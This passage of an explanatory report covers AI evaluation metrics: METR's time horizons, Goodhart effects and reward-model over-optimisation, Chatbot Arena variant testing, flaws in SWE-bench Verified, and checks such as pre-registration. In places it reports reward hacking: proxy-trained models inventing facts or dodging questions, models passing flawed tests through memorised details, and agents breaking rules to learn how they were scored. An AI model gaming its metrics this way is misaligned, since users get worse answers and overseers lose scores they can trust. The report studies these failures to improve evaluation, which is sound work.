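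Errors in the human times are harder to correct. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR overestimated, much as the top score among twenty similar models probably includes some luck. Barry's correction adds more random error to the times, measures how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to estimate the horizons with no error in the times. The method can suggest the size of the problem, but only very roughly, given the range of 0% to 60%.

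Some corrections lower the 50% horizon, but accounting for failed human attempts raises it. METR ignores these attempts when it calculates a task's length. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after six, METR counts it as a three-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR left them out because its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the true effect may be smaller.

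Barry considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these analysis decisions. METR estimates the effect of task choice by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that this gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates from the alternative analyses Barry considers reasonable generally fall within METR's intervals.

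Even that wide range applies only to the kinds of task METR wrote. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer. Anyone quoting a horizon measured on METR's tasks should therefore call it a software horizon.

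### When a tenfold increase is a small step

Benchmark scores usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that a small rise in a score can mean a huge gain in real ability, or a large rise a small gain, so scores cannot show how fast AI is progressing. Time horizons may not avoid this problem. Although two hours is twice as long as one, a task that takes people twice as long need not be harder for a model by any fixed amount.

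Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to test its assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. They replaced the line with a flexible curve that never falls, and used the same curve for every model. The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a 30-minute task is about as difficult for models as a 2-minute one.

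On the flat stretch, a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. Suppose a model needs 0.2 units of ability to move its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes, and 2 units to move it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. But with a slope of 1, the first gain raises the model's chance of passing a task from 50% to only 55%, while the second raises it from 50% to 88%. These figures are invented, but on the real curve the first jump also needs a much smaller gain in ability than the second.

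There is good evidence that the flexible curve describes the data better. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to some task families and predicted success on the others. They scored the predictions with four proper scoring rules, each under three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions of their method beat a common-slope version of METR's on all 12 combinations. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For several of these, the new estimates lie outside METR's original confidence intervals. For most individual models, however, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

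One of the two versions also treats repeated attempts at the same task as partly redundant. If attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all have the same result about 60% of the time. In METR's data they did 83% of the time, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

METR's overall finding holds despite this criticism. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The researchers do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, since neither method uses release dates to estimate them. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of software ability even where the number of minutes is wrong. But the early part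 of the trend is a poor guide to how much more useful each model was than the last, and the relationship between human time and difficulty may bend again on tasks longer than today's.

### Comparing models with human reliability

METR's fixed success rates don't account for human reliability. Its human testers also failed some tasks, and did so more often as the tasks got longer. One proposed alternative, the human-relative horizon, is the length of the longest task on which a model succeeds at least as often as the testers did. This is where the model's success curve crosses a similar curve fitted to human attempts. On the same models, the human-relative horizon doubles every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubles every 6.8 months.

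Much of this difference can come from the geometry of the two curves. Suppose the human curve has h = 4 hours and β = 0.3, and every model has β = 0.6. The curves cross where

0.6(ln h − ln t) = 0.3(ln 4 − ln t),

which gives t = h²/4, with both times in hours. Models with 50% horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours then have human-relative horizons of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours. Each doubling of the first measure multiplies the second by four, so the human-relative horizon doubles twice as often even though both measures describe the same improvement.

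The closer the two slopes are, the greater the effect. The human-relative horizon grows β/(β − β_H) times as fast on a logarithmic scale, where β_H is the slope of the human curve. A human slope 72% as steep as the models' would shorten a doubling time of 6.8 months to 1.9 months. A small error in either slope could therefore greatly change the growth rate.

The human slope is the weakest part of the calculation. METR asked people to work as quickly as possible because it wanted to know how long tasks take, and many of the human failures had little to do with ability. If people were especially likely to abandon long tasks, the human curve would fall too steeply. In the example above, if the human slope is 0.1 instead of 0.3, each doubling of the 50% horizon multiplies the human-relative horizon by 2.3 instead of 4. The human-relative horizon is useful because an employer comparing a model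 with a person cares how often each fails. Measuring it would require human testers with enough time and motivation to finish, and several attempts at each long task.

### What depends on the metric

The choice of metric affects how long a model's time horizon is, how closely matched models rank and how fast the horizon appears to grow. But METR's original method, the flexible curve and the human-relative measure all show progress in the same direction, with the strongest new models completing longer tasks than their predecessors.

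Growth rates are more stable than levels as long as the metric stays the same. If METR doubled its estimate of every task's length, every horizon would double and the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave harder tasks to better human testers, which would make it underestimate the length of the longest tasks relative to the others and could affect the doubling time too.

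Errors of this kind matter much more for recent growth than for the whole trend. METR's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are really half as long as METR thinks, and the error builds up gradually over the range, the true figure is 12.3 doublings and growth is overstated by about 8%. But if the whole error arises between 2 and 16 hours, the three measured doublings are really two, and growth over that stretch is overstated by 50%. The second case is hard to rule out because, according to METR's announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 (2026), only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours have measured human times.

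Forecasts also depend on the period used to fit the trend. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time on its long-run trend at 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a later analysis of its data, finds growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. A model with a 16-hour horizon is 3.4 doublings away from 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. That would take about 22 months at METR's long-run rate and 12 months at the faster rate.

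In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she thought her forecast had been much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The 50% and 80% horizons had also begun to diverge after years of growing in step, which could mean that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

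Data from everyday work give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's series with figures that OpenAI and Google published for their own internal tasks. For matching models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

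These ratios do not show that METR's measurements were wrong by a factor of 33 or 41. METR had not measured these models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds another source of error. The tasks were also different. Some requests at work may be impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete, and an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 15% of tasks are impossible at any length, a model has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β = 1, this reduces its 80% horizon from a quarter of h to a sixteenth. Naam's comparison is still a strong reason not to use METR's hours to predict how much office work a model could take over.

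### After the 16-hour limit

METR last added a model to its Time Horizon 1.1 series in May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with 95% confidence limits of 8.5 and 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, and METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In August, METR's page still had no horizon for some other leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

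A separate estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why a horizon becomes unreliable when a model passes nearly every available task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks to measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. The original fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and a score of zero on each, reduced it to about 19 minutes, although the model's real results had not changed. The original data contained too few failures on long tasks to show the task length at which the model would stop succeeding.

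METR released an updated chart on 20 November 2026 as part of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

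Longer tasks should raise the 16-hour limit, but they make human performance harder to measure. Timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks is expensive, and much work of that length involves colleagues and changing instructions, which METR's earlier tasks did not include. Kwa points out that a three-year horizon could describe a model that matches a person with regular feedback from a manager, or one that can do the whole job alone. The two would need different tests and could have very different horizons.

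## Optimising a model against a metric

Developers use metrics to build models as well as to measure finished ones. They compare versions and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model to raise its score directly. Both forms of optimisation tend to raise the score by more than the quality it is meant to measure.

### What selection does on its own

Suppose a developer has n candidates, such as versions of a model or different answers to one question. As in the earlier model of Goodhart effects, each candidate has a hidden target quality G and a visible proxy score M, which equals G plus an error. G and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Choosing the candidate with the highest M is called best-of-n selection.

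The proxy score M has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 normally distributed values is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score is about 3.5. Half of the variance in M comes from G, so only half of this gain, about 1.8, is real.

| Candidates | Gain on the proxy | Gain in target quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
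| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

If the metric's errors are normally distributed and independent, selecting from more candidates keeps raising the target quality on average. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds less than the one before.

If the developer used a small set of questions and the winner was lucky, a second test with new questions would reveal the exaggeration, because the winner should score about 1.8. But if the metric consistently rewards something irrelevant, such as long answers, the winner will score 3.5 again and the second test won't reveal the exaggeration.

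### When further optimisation stops helping

Much depends on how common very large errors are. Normal errors have a light tail, so extreme values are extremely rare. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. This power law has a heavy tail. The largest of n errors is then around n^(1/3), or about 5 among 100 candidates and 100 among a million. If G is still normal, the best target quality is only about 2.5 among 100 candidates and 4.9 among a million.

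With a million candidates, the winner therefore almost certainly has an enormous error. Since the errors are independent of G, the winner's expected quality is close to average. Extreme selection thus loses nearly all of the improvement in quality that moderate selection would have produced.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimising a metric depends on how its errors are distributed. They rank candidates by the metric M and model stronger optimisation as keeping a smaller top fraction. When the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between M and the goal G among the remaining candidates falls towards zero, but extremely slowly.

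El-Mhamdi and Hoang's first theorem covers exponential error, whose tail is between those of the normal and the power law, with G spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the average error is 0.1, keeping the top 10% of candidates raises their average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Keeping only the top 1%, or even 0.01%, leaves it at 0.90. They call this a weak Goodhart's law, because further optimisation neither helps nor harms. In the strong form, which can occur when the error has a heavier tail than G, M and G become negatively correlated among the top candidates and further optimisation lowers quality.

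A high correlation between proxy and target does not show how strictly a developer can safely select candidates by the proxy. By rough estimates, if the correlation is 0.99 and the errors are normally distributed, selection is safe until the developer picks about one candidate in 50 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, the same correlation may not justify selecting more strictly than the top 14%.

If the errors are independent of G, even extreme selection cannot make expected quality worse than that of a random candidate. Selection can do worse than random only if large errors tend to occur in bad candidates, as when a chatbot's most impressive answers are the ones it made up. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs such a case, in which quality falls towards its minimum as the proxy rises. In that example, a lighter tail makes quality fall faster,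 so tail thickness is not the only thing that matters.

Maier and colleagues use these theorems to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down everything a developer wants, so nobody can measure the distribution of the errors or calculate in advance where optimisation becomes harmful. They consider the strong form a plausible default. Their argument about prediction is convincing, but ignorance of the error distribution is not evidence that it has a heavy tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and found results consistent with light-tailed errors, though they warn that future sources of reward may differ. A developer may also be able to detect when optimisation becomes harmful by checking the model against a better measure during optimisation.

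### The gold-standard experiment

Researchers at OpenAI did this in 2022 for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its ratings as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy and gold ratings of its answers.

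The proxy rating kept rising, while the gold rating rose, reached a peak and fell. The researchers described the gold rating, R, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they started:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and R peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, R peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. R is 1.18 with 100 candidates and 1.16 with 60,000. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

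Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it also fit results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold ratings and less over-optimisation, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold rating peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

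Normally distributed, independent noise cannot explain a falling gold rating. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their experiment involved no people, so it could not measure any difference between the ratings people give and what they want.

### What later experiments changed

The rise and fall occurs with more than one training method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, although another simple curve fitted about as well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimisation is remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

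A proxy's errors about the best answers matter most, because optimisation moves the model towards those answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that made mistakes in different places. When a proxy reversed the order of the best answers, results could look acceptable after a little optimisation but collapsed after more. A proxy that ranked the best answers correctly was good enough to guide training. Average accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a proxy will work under optimisation.

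The 2022 experiment did not produce a clear formula for the value of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold rating they could reach rose linearly with √(log M). This growth is very slow, since multiplying M by 500 raised √(log M) by only 40%. Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth comparing can grow at most roughly in proportion to M. The exact formula is less certain than the slow growth, because log M alone fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They also simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting existing answers instead of training a model.

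*Rentseeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) later found that true quality levelled off instead of falling, and that 41% to 66% of the gain on the proxy had no matching gain in quality. It also compared two equally accurate proxies. Models trained on the one that favoured confident details invented facts about non-existent things in 97% to 100% of tests, while models trained on the one that favoured signs of diligence avoided answering 67% to 98% of factual questions. A developer who knew only the proxies' accuracy could not have predicted either failure.

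### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Some companies have applied best-of-n selection to the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, by testing variants privately and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that over the same three months, Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4 and Google tested 10. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

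Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to measure the effect of luck, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so the difference is consistent with chance, as the leaderboard's operators pointed out. But a company that publishes only its best score exploits this chance variation. If each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical variants will score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were further apart, at 1059 and 1097.

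LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company could test multiple variants and that the testing policy had been public since March 2024. It puts the resulting bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says the bias disappears as new votes come in. It rejects a simulated gain of 100 points because the researchers chose the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. The simulation is indeed weak evidence about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the gain as about 100 points with 10 variants in one place and about 50 points with 20 in another.

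Even after new votes have removed the effect of luck, a model can still rank higher because it appeals more to Arena's visitors. The operators argued that it is good to help companies find their best models, but this is true only if visitors' votes are a good guide to quality. Meta's highly ranked entry was an experimental version of Llama 4, and the operators later said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version for human preference (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Willison objected that the operators' first reply ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best.

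Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different amounts of Arena data. The version trained without Arena data beat a Llama model on 23.5% of the prompts in ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena questions, while the version trained on 70% Arena data beat it on 49.9%. Scores on the MMLU exam questions changed little, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's operators replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the result does not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The experiment is still evidence that training on similar questions can greatly improve a test score without improving exam performance.

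LMArena has since changed its rules. In May 2025, it began marking a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel. It also promised to publish a list of retired models and all votes used for the leaderboard. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required companies that list a model before its release to confirm in writing that the released version will be identical. Scores for any model tested anonymously are now preliminary until it has enough new votes. Singh and colleagues had proposed allowing at most three variants at a time and publishing every score. Under the latest policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test multiple variants with no stated limit, and Arena shares the results only with the company.

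### When the same metric tunes and grades

A machine-translation system can generate several translations of a sentence and output the one that an automatic quality metric scores highest. If researchers then evaluate the system with the same metric, they partly measure how well it selects for that metric's mistakes. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal et al., 2025) calls this problem metric interference.

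Using a second metric helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In the example with 100 candidates, the developer's choice gained 3.5 on the first metric and 1.8 in true quality. Suppose a second metric has errors of the same size, and r is the correlation between the two metrics' errors. The same choice then gains 1.8 × (1 + r) on the second metric:

| Correlation between errors | Gain on the second metric | True gain |
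|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

A rival system with a true quality of 2.2, whose developer used neither metric, would score about 2.2 on both. Although it is the better system, it would lose under the first metric, and also under the second if the correlation were 0.5. Two metrics trained on the same human ratings may well share errors of this kind.

An AI judge creates a similar risk when it comes from the same family as the model it grades. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did. Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect in training. A proxy from the same family added about 0.1 standard deviations to a model's reward, and this advantage did not grow with optimisation.

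### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix an unreliable benchmark. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, used real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, but many of its tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three checking each one. They ruled out 68.3%, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably already seen some of the material.

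By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Of the 138 difficult tasks it audited, 35.5% had tests that required unstated details of the solution, 18.8% had tests for features the description did not mention, and another 5.1% had other faults. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task.

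The flawed tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the full benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only about three points above 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail that the tests required but that was missing from the task. The detail appeared in the project's later release notes.

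OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies and found that they had memorised some of the material. It did not measure how much this contamination had raised their scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make competitors' models look better. The specific faults in the tests are still strong evidence that small differences between the top scores no longer meant much.

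OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its tasks also came from the history of existing software projects. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation and estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that accept incomplete repairs. The best score is higher than the estimated share of sound tasks, so the top model must have passed some of the broken ones.

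In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task in either benchmark. Without these verdicts, other researchers cannot recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

### Ways to limit the damage

The most useful precaution is to tune a model with one metric and judge it with another. In the 2022 experiment, the turning point was visible in the gold rating but not in the proxy rating. The second metric should come from a different source, such as human experts if the first is an AI judge. It also loses its independence if developers consult it too often. A team that compares 100 versions on the second metric and keeps the best is selecting on that metric too. Keeping the metric secret may not be enough with capable models, since METR reported in August 2026 that agents had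 broken rules mainly to learn how they were scored.

Early stopping means ending optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. Stopping too soon loses little of the gain if the gold rating is already near its peak. In the best-of-n example, 100 candidates gave 94% of the gain available from 1,400. Developers can also penalise KL divergence during training, but in the 2022 experiment this had the same effect on the gold rating as stopping early. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite such a penalty and be no more useful than the model it started from. A limit on KL divergence that suits one method may also not suit another, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar improvement. Developers should therefore decide when to stop by periodically checking a second metric,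 and take the final score from a third set of questions.

Penalties for answers that fail an independent check may also help. For a model that always cheats, checking half of the answers with a penalty of 2 gives the same expected penalty as checking 5% with a penalty of 20. But Wang and colleagues found in their experiments that frequent, mild penalties worked better than rare, severe ones, and that checking answers at random was as efficient as targeting suspicious ones. Developers who cannot tell in advance which answers are suspicious could therefore check at random, but the checks have to detect the faults that the proxy misses.

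Limits on submissions reduce the role of luck on a leaderboard. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three identical variants scores about 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. But a company can still test hundreds of variants on its own imitation of the leaderboard before submitting three. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts the company submitted, though it could discourage companies from testing unfinished models. Requiring new votes after release works well against luck, but not against tuning a model to please voters.

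New questions protect against memorised answers if they don't repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts sent to Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. SWE-bench Pro shows that a replacement test can have the same faults as the original, so new tasks need the same checks as old ones.

Reward models need updating too, because their training data become less relevant as the chatbot changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold rating by βd ln k. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimisation, but with smaller gains each time.

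Changing a test also makes scores harder to compare over time. Evaluators can run several older models on both versions to see how much of a change in scores comes from the new questions.

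## Checking that a reported result does not depend on one metric

When a team reports that one model scored better than another, readers cannot tell from the scores whether a different metric would have favoured the other model, or whether the team tried several metrics before picking one. The team can help by writing down its choices before it sees the results and by scoring the same answers with other metrics afterwards.

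### Writing the plan before the results

Many researchers in medicine, psychology and economics register a time-stamped plan of their analysis before they carry it out. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts this practice to machine learning. It proposes registering one plan before training, which covers the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metrics and the baselines, and another just before the final test.

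Their example is a set of social media posts. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right nearly 100% of the time. A model that predicts the number of re-posts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. The first result looks impressive because few posts reach ten re-posts. If 2% do, a program that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. A researcher who tried both versions might publish only the first.

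Hofman and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to use their template, and concluded that several might have produced biased results without it. Interviews like these suggest that a plan can prevent mistakes, but they give little idea of how often it does.

For a comparison of models, the plan should state:

- the target quality, in words that a user would recognise
- the main metric, and why it is a good proxy for that quality
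- the other metrics that the team considers defensible
- the smallest difference that would matter in practice
- the rule that will turn the results into a conclusion

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, applies the same idea to the design of the test. One of its questions is whether the evaluation's developers published a dated plan, with the intended claims and the criteria for choosing tasks, before building it.

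*SHELF* (2026), a benchmark for bibliographic tasks, gives an example of a decision rule for checking whether a benchmark ranks models in the same order as two collections of real texts do. The rule required a rank correlation of at least 0.6, with a lower confidence limit above zero, on at least three of four versions of the task and against both collections. All four versions passed. *SHELF* discloses that the result for one version, on a smaller group of models, was already known when the rule was set, so only the other three were real tests.

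A plan cannot settle every choice. *On Decision-Valued Maps and Representational Dependence* (2026) cites earlier research in which conclusions varied even when researchers followed registered protocols, because the protocols left some decisions implicit.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

Few benchmark papers give readers enough information to judge how much a result depends on its metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. It drew these from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced the set to 2,189, a language model screened out papers that did not fit the topic, and experts made the final selection from the remaining 522. The 29 reviewers answered the same questions about every paper.

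| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Used exact match for at least some answers | 81.3% |
| Used only exact match | 40.7% |
| Gave partial credit for at least some answers | 20.9% |
| Used an AI judge for at least some answers | 17.1% |
| Used human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures what it should | 53.4% |

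Two in five papers relied on exact match alone, so readers cannot tell from the published results whether partial credit would have changed the conclusions. The percentages are approximate because one main reviewer judged each paper. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted ones.

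Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts:

1. Define the quality and its limits, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure only that quality, for example by checking whether models lose marks over the answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the quality.
4. Say where any reused questions came from, and compare the results with those on the original benchmark.
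5. Test for contamination, and keep some questions private.
6. Justify the sample size, and report uncertainty for every main score.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for reasons unrelated to the quality.
8. Explain why the tasks and metrics suit the quality.

The checklist was tried on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K's developers had defined the task clearly, written new questions and repeated their runs, but they had not analysed the errors or kept any questions private. Models later did much worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination.

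Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the completed checklist and explain every item they skip. But the checklist does not include scoring the same answers by more than one metric, so a benchmark could meet every item and still give a result that holds only under exact match.

### Scoring the same answers again

Statisticians call a similar check multiverse analysis. They list the reasonable ways to analyse a dataset, carry out all of them and report how the result varies. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) adds the condition that every analysis must estimate the same quantity. Otherwise the results may differ because the analyses estimate different things.

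If users will act on answers without checking them, plain accuracy does not belong in the set of metrics used to test the result, because it scores "I don't know" the same as a dangerous mistake. If nobody knows exactly how much harm an error does, a penalty of one point per error and a penalty of three both belong. The team can still publish the accuracy, but should explain in advance why it will not count for or against the conclusion.

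The simplest summary is a count of the metrics that support the conclusion, such as eight out of ten. This does not mean that the conclusion has an 80% probability of being true. If seven of the ten metrics are slightly different measures of word overlap, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven.

Metrics can also share a less obvious source of error. Benchmarks that measure the same concept should agree with one another more than with benchmarks that measure other concepts, which Kearns describes as the core of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, found that they often don't. Whether two benchmarks used AI judges predicted the similarity of their results better than whether they measured the same concept. Three more metrics with the same AI judge may therefore provide little extra evidence. To check their own results, the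 researchers replaced their default judge with a different model. All nine main results held, and no statistic moved by more than 0.06, though the check did not cover the benchmarks that had their own judges.

Which of two models scores higher can depend on the instructions given to an AI judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge the answers that two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, had given to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers under eight sets of instructions, and the results were put on a scale where 50 means that the two models are equal. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly ahead, scoring between 53.0 and 53.9, under the four sets that required the judge to reason before its verdict. It was slightly behind, scoring between 49.4 and 49.9, under the four that asked for the verdict alone.

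The two models are nearly tied in the second group. Without reasoning, the judge declared far more draws (43.5% of prompts, against 18.5% with reasoning), which pulls the score towards 50. Some of the shorter instructions also omitted other steps, such as checking for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole change. The results support reporting a small lead for GPT-4.1 mini when the instructions require the judge to give an explanation, and no clear lead otherwise.

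Rankings of many models usually change most in the middle. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, then repeated the ranking with different benchmarks and scoring methods. A model trained for finance moved across nine positions, and two others trained for specialised fields moved across six. The models that were clearly the safest or least safe moved much less. A leaderboard could show this variation by printing each model's highest and lowest rank beside its main one.

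### Separating real differences from noise

Some changes between metrics are just noise. When Yorke reran the default judge with nothing changed, the overall score moved by about one point, but the winner or tie changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of the outcomes. About 20% would have changed anyway, so the excess over noise was 6.7 percentage points.

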